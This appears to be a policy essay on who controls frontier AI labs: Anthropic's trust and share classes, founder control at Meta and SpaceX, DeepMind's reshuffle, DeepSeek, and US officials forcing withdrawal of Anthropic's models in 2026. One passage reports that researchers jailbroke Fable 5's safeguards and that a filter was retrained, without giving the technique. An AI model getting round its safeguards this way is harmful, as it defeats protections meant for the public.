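Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under the rules of the Nasdaq stock exchange, where its shares trade. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee the nomination of new ones, but it exempts controlled companies. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating and corporate governance committee. The founders can already elect three directors, and her committee seat gives them no more votes, but it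 lets her take part in the board's discussions of who should join it. The trustees still make the final choice for their four seats, but part-time trustees who need a candidate quickly may welcome the committee's suggestion. Anthropic could have filled the committee with independent directors anyway.

### Who can end the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it called it an experiment and described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. Longterm Wiki, an online reference that uses AI to check its entries, gives 75% of voting power as one of the thresholds that applied until November 2025. Class T shares and non-voting preferred stock did not count towards it. Stockholders could also change the trust through majorities of the founders' and preferred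 shares. The threshold is now reportedly 85%.

The effect of an 85% threshold depends on whether the founders' new share counts. If it does, the founders start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Outside investors could not end the trust alone, because all Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the votes.

If only Class A shares count, the founders have much less influence over the result. They each own about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.7 billion in all, roughly a tenth of the company. Their portion of the Class A votes is larger because Amazon, Google and other business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. Anyone with more than 15% of the Class A votes could save the trust. The founders may be close to that now, but once they have given away 80% of their shares, they will own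 about 2% of the company.

Employees other than the founders may matter more than the investors. The prospectus also created Class E stock for them, which carries no right to profits and gives them a vote only on certain matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the full prospectus, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

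Suppose Dario Amodei wants to launch a model, and the trust's four directors refuse and then dismiss him. The founders fill only three board seats, so they cannot restore him by electing a new board. They could, however, ask employees to vote with them to overrule the trust. The employees would then not need to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to get their chief executive back.

This is in some ways an improvement. A vote is more orderly than a mass resignation, and employees who agreed with the trust could defeat the founders by refusing to vote with them. Many employees also know a lot about the risks of the models they build. But they usually own shares in the company and work for the founders, so they are hardly neutral judges of a decision that would cost them money and remove a leader they may admire.

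The table assumes seven directors and Mowshowitz's reading of the employees' role.

| Holder | What they can do | What they can block |
|---|---|---|
| The trust (Class T) | Elect and remove four directors | Through those directors, anything that needs the board's approval |
| Founders (Class F) | Elect the other three directors; decide ordinary shareholder votes | A sale of the company; an attempt to end the trust, if their share counts |
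| Employees (Class E) | Help the founders overrule the trust | The same attempt, by refusing to join it |
| Public investors (Class A) | Decide a vote when the founders are deadlocked; elect three directors after the founders' share has gone | Very little until then |
| Amazon, Google and other partners (Class N) | Sell their shares to outsiders, who then usually gain a vote | Only matters on which the law gives them a vote |

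A sale of the company appears in two rows because it ordinarily needs approval from both the board and the shareholders. The founders and the trust can therefore each block a sale, even to a rich buyer.

Anthropic has also planned for Class T passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. These provisions are a weak substitute for the trust. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the company had wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. The stock market listing does, however, lower the stake a shareholder needs to sue over how directors balance public benefit against profit.

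### The unpublished agreements

Anthropic's reluctance to publish the exact rules for ending the trust became an issue in itself because those rules matter so much. In early October 2026, loops examined the charter and found that its only procedure for turning Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. He concluded that the power to dissolve the trust must lie in the trust agreement, which was not public. The trust also appeared to be party to a separate, unpublished voting agreement that might commit it to electing particular directors. On 22 October, four days before the prospectus came out, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's governing terms as undisclosed.

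The prospectus explained much more about the share classes, but a summary cannot replace the agreements, because small differences in wording could change the outcome of a dispute. An outsider would want to know which shares count towards the threshold, how long a group of stockholders must have held shares before acting, and whether the trust has promised anyone its votes. Anthropic could answer these questions by publishing two documents, with commercial details removed if necessary.

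AI Lab Watch's essay takes the secrecy as a sign that the terms would look bad. One reader commented that the terms might instead be strong, and that Anthropic might not want its investors to worry about a repeat of OpenAI's crisis. Both explanations fit the evidence, but both are weakened by the fact that large investors have presumably seen the terms already, so the secrecy mainly affects the public.

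### What the trustees know

Anthropic said in 2023 that it had looked for trustees who were thoughtful, had strong character and deeply understood AI's risks and benefits. Only one of the first five, Paul Christiano, was an AI alignment researcher. He now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. The other three came from charities: Neil Buddy Shah from the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Kanika Bahl from Evidence Action and Zach Robinson from Effective Ventures US.

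Shah, who chairs the trust, is the only one of the five who is still a trustee. Later appointees have come mostly from government and national security. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, had helped lead California's working group on frontier AI models. According to Anthropic, Shah said when Cuéllar joined that the trust needed people who understood AI's role in competition between countries. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.

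*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) covered the most recent appointment, in October. Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security. One of the trust's five seats was still empty after he joined.

The prospectus still lists AI safety first among the fields trustees are meant to have expertise in, but none of the four trustees in late October had made a career in it. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a similar complaint about the board, that at least one director chosen by the trust has shown no interest in the most extreme risks.

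There is a reasonable case for these choices. The trustees mainly choose directors, and someone who has run a large institution under political pressure may be good at judging who will stand firm. Bernanke led an independent body through a financial crisis while politicians attacked it. Stubbs can probably follow a technical argument about a safeguard even though the subject isn't his field.

The problem is one level down, in the board's safety and risk committee, which in October 2026 consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has useful experience from a career in an industry where regulators require proof of safety before a product goes on sale. But neither man is an AI researcher, while OpenAI's equivalent committee has two AI researchers. If nobody on the trust or the committee has studied how AI models fail, both have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them which test results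 are worrying. Adding one alignment researcher to the committee would help more than adding several to the trust, because the committee is much closer to the decisions.

### A trustee who joined the company

As a trustee, Cuéllar helped choose Anthropic's directors. In August 2026 he left the trust to take an executive post at the company, working for the managers whom those directors supervise.

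Anthropic requires its trustees to be financially disinterested so that they can judge the company without thinking of their own gain. Executives usually receive shares, so a trustee who can leave for an executive job is free of a financial stake only while serving. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did on the trust. But other trustees now know that the company sometimes hires trustees, and one who hopes for an offer has a reason not to annoy management.

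A cooling-off period bars former overseers from working for those they oversaw until a set time has passed. A one-year period would have kept Cuéllar from joining Anthropic until August 2027. Anthropic might have held the job open, but its needs and management could change a great deal in a year. The rule works because a trustee has much less reason to please a chief executive for the sake of a job that may no longer exist when the trustee is free to take it.

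Under this rule, Anthropic would have lost a year of his work, and some people might refuse to become trustees if it meant ruling out a job at the company. The second problem seems minor for a trust that recruits people late in distinguished careers, since someone like a former Federal Reserve chair does not need a job at Anthropic. It would be a bigger problem for younger AI safety researchers, who have few possible employers and whose knowledge the trust lacks. Anthropic could pay them during the waiting period, provided the payment did not depend on the company's goodwill.

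A cooling-off period would not have prevented the vacancy he left on the trust, since he could have resigned anyway. It also does not cover favours other than jobs. But it would take little effort and be easy to check, and the trustees could adopt it without waiting for a regulator.

### Ben & Jerry's and the case for a kill switch

People usually worry that overseers like the trustees will do too little, but Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate, argue that they may also do too much. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, their paper, examines companies that raise money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed "mission guardians" override those investors. According to Fortune (2026), only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever done this.

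When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a group of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. Then, in July 2021, the independent directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. They considered sales there inconsistent with their mission.

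Customers organised counter-boycotts, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and an activist investor intervened. The directors and Unilever sued each other. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. Fried and Reiter recount that in 2022 Unilever bypassed the directors and permanently allowed the licensee to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and in the territories under Israeli control. The directors had therefore harmed the investors and caused the opposite of what they wanted. In 2025 Unilever spun off its whole ice cream business.

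Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman, which nearly wiped out the investors and may have left the company less safe, because several of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. They think Anthropic is much less likely to suffer such a collapse, mainly because a large majority of its stockholders can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. They expect this power, which they call a "kill switch", to deter the trustees from overreaching. If it doesn't, investors can get rid of the trustees.

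Three companies are very few to generalise from, and one of them has had no crisis. It is also hard to tell how much of Unilever's loss came from this dispute, since the company had many other products and problems. More importantly, overreach was not the only cause of the two failures. In both cases the guardians had enough power to start a dispute but not enough to win it. The Ben & Jerry's directors could announce the end of a licence, but they could not stop Unilever from handing the brand to the licensee. OpenAI's directors could dismiss a chief executive but could not keep the staff. One remedy is to give guardians less power, as Fried and Reiter recommend. Another is to give them a narrower power that they can enforce.

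The prospectus also complicates the case for Anthropic's kill switch. If the founders' share counts towards an 85% threshold, investors can no longer remove the trustees unless most of the founders agree. Trustees who harmed investors but pleased the founders would then be quite safe. Trustees would be most likely to be removed when they opposed the founders, who are best placed to gather the votes against them.

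### Whether the trust is too weak

AI Lab Watch's essay argues that stockholders' power to end the trust could keep the trustees from acting against stockholders' interests even if nobody ever used it. Fried and Reiter expect much the same effect but, unlike the critics, count it as an advantage. The two sides disagree less about how the trustees will behave than about whether it is worse for a trust to stop something harmless or to allow something dangerous.

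For an ice cream company the answer is fairly easy. At worst, the guardians lose a lot of the investors' money, or their silence lets ice cream be sold somewhere they did not want it sold. At a frontier AI company, silence is much more dangerous, mostly to people who own no shares. This is a strong reason to accept some costly mistakes by the trustees, but it does not justify making them impossible to remove, because trustees who drove the researchers to a less careful competitor could also make the world more dangerous.

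The essay's title goes too far in suggesting that the trust may be powerless. As one reader replied, the trust's power is limited but real, because stockholders need a very large majority to overrule it. Another reader answered that OpenAI's board also had a real legal power in 2023 and failed when it tried to use it. The essay's concern that Amazon and Google could supply the votes to end the trust has become less pressing, since their Class N shares generally have no vote. The main concern now is how the founders and employees would vote.

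The trust's visible actions so far are appointments, from which outsiders can learn little about how it would behave in a serious conflict. The trustees could be persuading directors and executives in private or avoiding disagreement. They could help outsiders tell which by publishing a short annual account of the warnings they received from the company and whether they objected.

Anthropic could also make the trust stronger without making it permanent. At present, stockholders could overcome the trustees' opposition to a decision by voting to end the trust. If such a vote took effect only after six months, the trust's directors would stay in place long enough to hold back a dangerous model, and stockholders could still remove trustees who abused their position. Investors might lose a lot of money during the delay, but it would also give the trustees time to explain themselves, and the founders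 and employees time to change their minds.

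## Companies whose founder cannot be voted out

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX each control most of their company's votes alone. Each is also chief executive and chair of the board, with no date by which he must leave. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, have to agree with one another before they can use their majority, and a trust picks most of the board.

Both companies build frontier AI, SpaceX through xAI, which it bought in February 2026. By August, a testing company was ranking models from Meta and xAI above the best one Google had released, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026).

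### Meta: 13.5% of the shares, 60.8% of the votes

Meta's publicly traded Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, reports that the company had 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares in April 2026. Zuckerberg held nearly all of the Class B shares, so he could cast about 3.42 billion of the company's 5.62 billion votes, or 60.8%, with 13.5% of the stock.

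If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, he needs just over one eleventh of the company's shares to outvote all the other shareholders combined. With exactly one share in every eleven, he would tie them, because his one share carries as many votes as the other ten. Zuckerberg could sell nearly a third of his stake and keep his majority, as long as the shares he sold dropped to one vote each.

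Meta's directors serve one-year terms. The company counts eleven of its twelve 2026 nominees as independent, but Zuckerberg's votes decide who is elected. Dina Powell McCormick left the board in December 2025 and now works in Meta's management, a move similar to Cuéllar's from Anthropic's trust to Anthropic itself.

At Meta's 2026 shareholder meeting, the investor NorthStar Asset Management asked the company to move to one vote per share within about seven years. NorthStar says that 88% of outside shareholders backed the idea in 2025. Even unanimous support from them would have been only 39% of the votes. The board opposed the request and a more modest one to publish voting results separately for each class of shares. Separate results would have shown how often outside shareholders disagree with Zuckerberg, without reducing his power.

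### SpaceX: a chief executive whom the board cannot dismiss

Musk had about 82% of SpaceX's votes after it sold shares to the public in June 2026, according to its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). He had about 46% of the shares, counting 1.3 billion that he will keep only if he meets performance targets and other conditions. He can already vote those 1.3 billion shares, which carry about a fifth of the company's votes.

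SpaceX also uses ten-vote Class B shares, but its charter protects the founder much more than Meta's structure does. Meta's directors could remove Zuckerberg, although he could then replace them. At SpaceX, only the Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chair or director, and he holds more than 90% of that class. Fund overseers pointed out in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that he can lose his job only by voting against himself. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called the clause "not common" in Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive.

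The Class B shareholders also elect 51% of the directors. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected that this right lasts as long as a single Class B share exists, so it could continue even if Musk lost his majority of the overall vote.

The charter's one real limit on Musk is that a Class B share becomes an ordinary share if he sells it to an outsider, so he can't simply sell control of xAI's models along with his shares. Transfers to family members and certain trusts are exempt.

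Shareholders other than Musk can do little. They need 3% of the stock, worth about $53 billion at the expected offer price, to sue on the company's behalf. To win against a director or officer, they must prove something as serious as fraud or a knowing violation of law. A shareholder who wants to put an ordinary proposal to a vote must first canvass the holders of 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold about 18%, so no one can meet this requirement without canvassing him.

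*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes that the law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. At SpaceX, such a committee might learn of dangers that directors would otherwise miss. But Musk could remove its members without giving a reason, so it would restrain him only if the law also protected them from removal and let them block a release.

### Google DeepMind: a head whom the parent company can replace

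Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Its founders, including Demis Hassabis, then spent years trying to loosen Google's control. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had sought a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google refused, and that spring DeepMind's leaders told staff the talks were over. Because the founders had already sold the company, their only leverage was persuasion and the threat of leaving.

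On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu did not receive the title of chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

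It is not entirely clear who decided this. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains the memos that Pichai and Hassabis sent to employees. Hassabis wrote that he had decided to hand over, while Pichai wrote that the two had long been discussing a new role for Hassabis. Hassabis may well have wanted to go, but only Google could abolish the chief executive's post and place his successor directly under Pichai.

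Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power to Google's headquarters in California and reduced the laboratory's independence. Google denied this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. According to Peers in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day, so the practical difference may be small.

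The reshuffle came after Google's next flagship model had missed several release dates. Engineers blamed the delay on a failure to prioritise coding, not on too much caution. But Google could have made the same change if DeepMind had been late because its head wanted more safety tests, and a parent company doesn't have to say why it is replacing a leader.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day to co-found a public benefit corporation. He told the New York Times that working outside a listed company left room for decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. Alphabet is listed, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through ten-vote shares, which gives it some protection from stock market pressure. The two founders can elect the board that oversees Pichai, who can replace the head of DeepMind.

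### DeepSeek: an owner who answers to the state

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded. Chinese company records from early 2025 showed that Liang controlled DeepSeek through a large majority stake. Like Musk, he could not be voted out by other shareholders.

The Chinese state can put pressure on him without owning shares. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, so officials can hold up a release. They can also restrict a founder's movements. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

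Jack Ma's loss of control over the payments company Ant Group is the best-known example of what the state can do to a founder. In October 2020 Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later they halted Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control, cutting his share of the votes from more than half to about 6%.

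Little is publicly known about how far officials direct Liang's decisions, and DeepSeek may have more freedom than this history suggests. But a leader in his position has good reason not to displease the government, whether it wants more caution or less. Other founders could not learn a clear rule from Ma's case, because nobody had told him in advance which criticism would make him lose his company.

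### Does founder control protect long-term aims?

Companies usually say that dual-class shares let founders pursue a longer-term vision, while critics say that the shares make founders less accountable (Fortune, 2026). Meta's board gives the companies' usual defence and also says that various studies have found no harm to performance.

The defence is partly right. In October 2025, investors alarmed by Meta's spending on AI cut its market value by $214 billion. NorthStar lists this among the failures that one vote per share might have prevented. The episode also shows how much pressure Zuckerberg can withstand, since a chief executive without his votes might have had to cut the spending or leave. But here his votes protected a plan to build AI faster. They would equally protect a founder who wanted to delay a dangerous model, but nothing in Meta's share structure makes a founder more likely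 to want that.

Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel make the main academic case against permanent founder control in their 2017 article *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. They accept that a founder may be the best person to run a company when it first sells shares. But the founder's advantage tends to fade as the founder ages and the business changes. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, so they bear less of the cost of their own mistakes. Zuckerberg now bears about 13.5 cents of every dollar that Meta loses. And a founder who enjoys being in charge has little reason to give up control, even when doing so would make the company worth more.

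Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore propose that the extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) applies the first part of the argument to Musk, who is 54, and asks whether even his admirers can be certain he will be a suitable leader at 74 or 84.

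Evidence from the stock market broadly supports them. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with dual-class shares did about 19 percentage points better than similar stocks, and those with a single class of shares did 2.4 points worse. The gap may be partly because founders of the most promising companies can demand the most votes.

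*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, a 2018 paper by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, found that dual-class companies start out with higher valuations than similar single-class ones, but that on average the difference disappears within six to nine years of listing. In the same year, Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared dual-class companies whose share structure had an expiry date with those whose structure had none. At least seven years after listing, the companies without an expiry date traded at a significant discount to those with one. Companies that accept an expiry date may be better run in other ways, so the date may not explain the whole gap.

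All of this research measures value to shareholders. If a frontier model causes a disaster, most of the victims will own no shares in the company that built it. A founder could make investors rich for thirty years while taking risks that the public would not have accepted, and share prices would show little sign of those risks.

### What an expiry date would do

Neither Meta nor SpaceX has an expiry date for its founder's extra votes. The Council of Institutional Investors recommends that such votes end seven years after a company lists. Under that rule, Zuckerberg's would have ended in 2019, since Meta listed in 2012, and Musk's would end in 2033. Even that is very late for a frontier AI company, given how quickly AI improves. Seven years before SpaceX listed, OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page.

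An expiry date for the founders' extra votes would affect the two founders very differently. With one vote per share, Zuckerberg would have 13.5% of Meta's votes and would have to win over other shareholders. Musk would still have about 46% of SpaceX's votes, or 40% without the shares he has yet to earn. But many small investors never vote. Meta (2026) reported that about 80% of its Class A shares took part in its May meeting, and 46% would be a majority of the votes cast at SpaceX if its other shareholders had the same turnout. An expiry clause would therefore change very little at SpaceX unless it also ended Musk's special protection from dismissal and his share class's right to choose 51% of the board.

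The harder problem is who gains the power that the founder loses. In an ordinary company, the other shareholders gain it, as Bebchuk and Kastiel want. In an AI company, those shareholders may be the people pressing for an early release. If the founder's control were due to expire in the seventh year and the founder was holding back a dangerous model in the sixth, investors could wait. An expiry date would therefore be safer in a company where some other body, such as a protected safety committee, could still block a release. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, in which its trust will keep its majority of the board after the founders' share lapses.

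A vote every few years on renewing the founder's control might work better than a single expiry date, because the founder would have to explain the company's record each time. But investors would still decide, and they would probably care more about profits than safety tests.

### Death and incapacity

A clause that ended a founder's extra votes on death or incapacity would be easier to defend, because the argument for founder control rests on the founder's own abilities. Both companies currently let the votes pass to someone else. Meta has warned investors that Zuckerberg's shares will go to whomever he has designated, according to TipRanks. The Harvard forum article presumes that Musk's would go to his heirs or the managers of his trusts, whom the prospectus does not identify. Most of his shares are in a single trust, and he is its trustee. By the prospectus's figures, his successor as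 trustee could cast about 60% of SpaceX's votes. That person could then decide who runs xAI, though nobody outside would have checked their competence or honesty.

If the shares instead converted to ordinary shares when he died, his heirs would keep their full value and lose only the extra votes. The company could also name in advance who would take over decisions about its models, so that nobody had to choose a successor during a crisis.

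A charter clause covering incapacity is harder to write than one covering death, because incapacity often comes on gradually and a powerful person may hide or deny it. A board that the founder elects is badly placed to declare him unfit. The clause would need to let someone else start the process, perhaps a court advised by independent doctors, and provide a temporary replacement while the court decided. It would not cover a healthy founder with poor judgement.

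## Government officials who decide on AI releases

In June 2026, a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models. Neither the company's trust nor its founders made that decision. An official with this power controls frontier AI as much as any chief executive does, so the same five questions apply.

### Early access by agreement

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. A model is covered if its hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles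 electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting White House advisers and other officials.

One clause rules out reading the order as a mandatory licensing scheme. Another denies everyone the right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that believed it was treated unfairly under the framework could not sue based on the order alone.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for cyberdefence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computers, found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government learned of their report.

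Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere in the world. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to News Times (2026), which reprinted a Bloomberg report, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

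The legal tool was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. Lutnick cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. He also cited a regulation meant to keep American technology from the military-intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

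It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user never receives the model's weights. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked the power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the legal basis was novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks a model's answers could arguably count as controlled technology if they help someone carry out a cyberattack.

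### Two accounts of the danger

Rozenshtein gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the letter was "based on our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call.

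Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said the jailbreak had revealed only minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, but that all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

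Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the government has published nothing to compare them with. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate. Lutnick may still have had a defensible reason to act. Somebody had got past the safeguards within three days of release, and an official who waits for proof that a hacking tool has caused harm may act too late to prevent it.

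### What Anthropic could do about it

The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications. Kessler told the committee that there was no such review before the letter and that the law did not require one.

Export regulations let companies appeal most of the bureau's actions, but the appeal goes to the under secretary, whose decision is final. Anthropic would have been asking Kessler, the under secretary, to overrule his own superior. The 2018 statute also exempts export control decisions from the law under which courts usually review federal agencies' actions. Challengers can still argue that officials exceeded their powers. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on that ground on 23 June.

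Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had and whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard. They also asked who in the administration could restore access, which members of Congress should already know.

Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, though he kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then it had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless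 coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for the testers' research. Some of these measures probably make the models safer, but a company can hardly refuse what officials ask when they have just switched off its best products.

### OpenAI's limited release

Two White House offices, the national cyber director's office and the science and technology policy office, asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said that the model's abilities were close to those of Mythos and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Lutnick also discussed the model with Sam Altman.

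The preview began on 26 June with 20 partners. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI supplied names and officials responded to them. Officials published no criteria and offered no appeal. The administration cleared a broad release in early July.

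OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and people defending computer systems. OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just watched the Commerce Department shut down its rival's best models. Kessler later made the connection himself when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

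### Who holds the posts

In October 2026 Trump added a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to manage the government's relationship with AI companies. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

| Post | Part in AI releases | Who chooses the holder | Senate confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce secretary (Howard Lutnick) | Signed the June letters | President | Yes |
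| Under secretary for industry and security (Jeffrey Kessler) | Runs export controls | President | Yes |
| Director of CAISI | Tests models and advises | Commerce Department | No |
| National cyber director (Sean Cairncross) | Office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | President | Yes |
| Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy | Office joined in that request | President | Yes |
| Director of the NSA | Decides which models the framework covers | President | Yes |
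| Head of the Super Intelligence Force (Jay Clayton) | Leads dealings with AI companies | President | Not for this role, though his intelligence post requires it |

None of these officials has the job security that might let them resist a president. Trump can dismiss any of his appointees at any time without giving a reason, and the Commerce Department can replace the head of CAISI. Even the NSA director, whose task under the order is largely technical, has no protection. Trump dismissed a previous director, Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, little more than a year after Haugh took the post.

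The law does not require any of these officials to understand AI. Lutnick ran a Wall Street firm, and Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most of the Commerce Department's expertise on frontier models is at CAISI, where Paul Christiano is an adviser, but CAISI cannot block a release. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for it to assess models systematically.

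### Money and divided roles

A criminal statute forbids executive branch officials, including part-time advisers, from working on a particular matter that affects their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. The official who appointed them can waive the rule if the interest seems too small to influence their work. Sacks, a venture capital investor, received White House waivers in 2025 for his AI and cryptocurrency holdings while he was advising Trump on both subjects. The statute does not apply to the president. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, gives the hypothetical example of a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family has invested in. It does not allege that this has happened.

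Senior officials who leave cannot contact their former department on a new employer's behalf for one year, or two years for cabinet members. But they can usually take a job at an AI company straight away, so this restriction is much weaker than a full cooling-off period.

An official can also have conflicting duties with no money at stake. Austin points to Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Ferguson revealed an investigation of several AI companies the morning after their leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and days later Trump appointed him to the Super Intelligence Force. A company under investigation may feel it has to please him in both roles. Ferguson also has reason to stay in the president's favour, because Trump dismissed two commissioners in 2025 for disagreeing with his priorities, although the statute allows dismissal only for cause.

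### What the government will not publish

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but nobody outside the process could read the result. The June order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. An official argued in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the government need not "broadcast" unclassified material. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, so some smaller companies have to guess at rules their largest competitors know.

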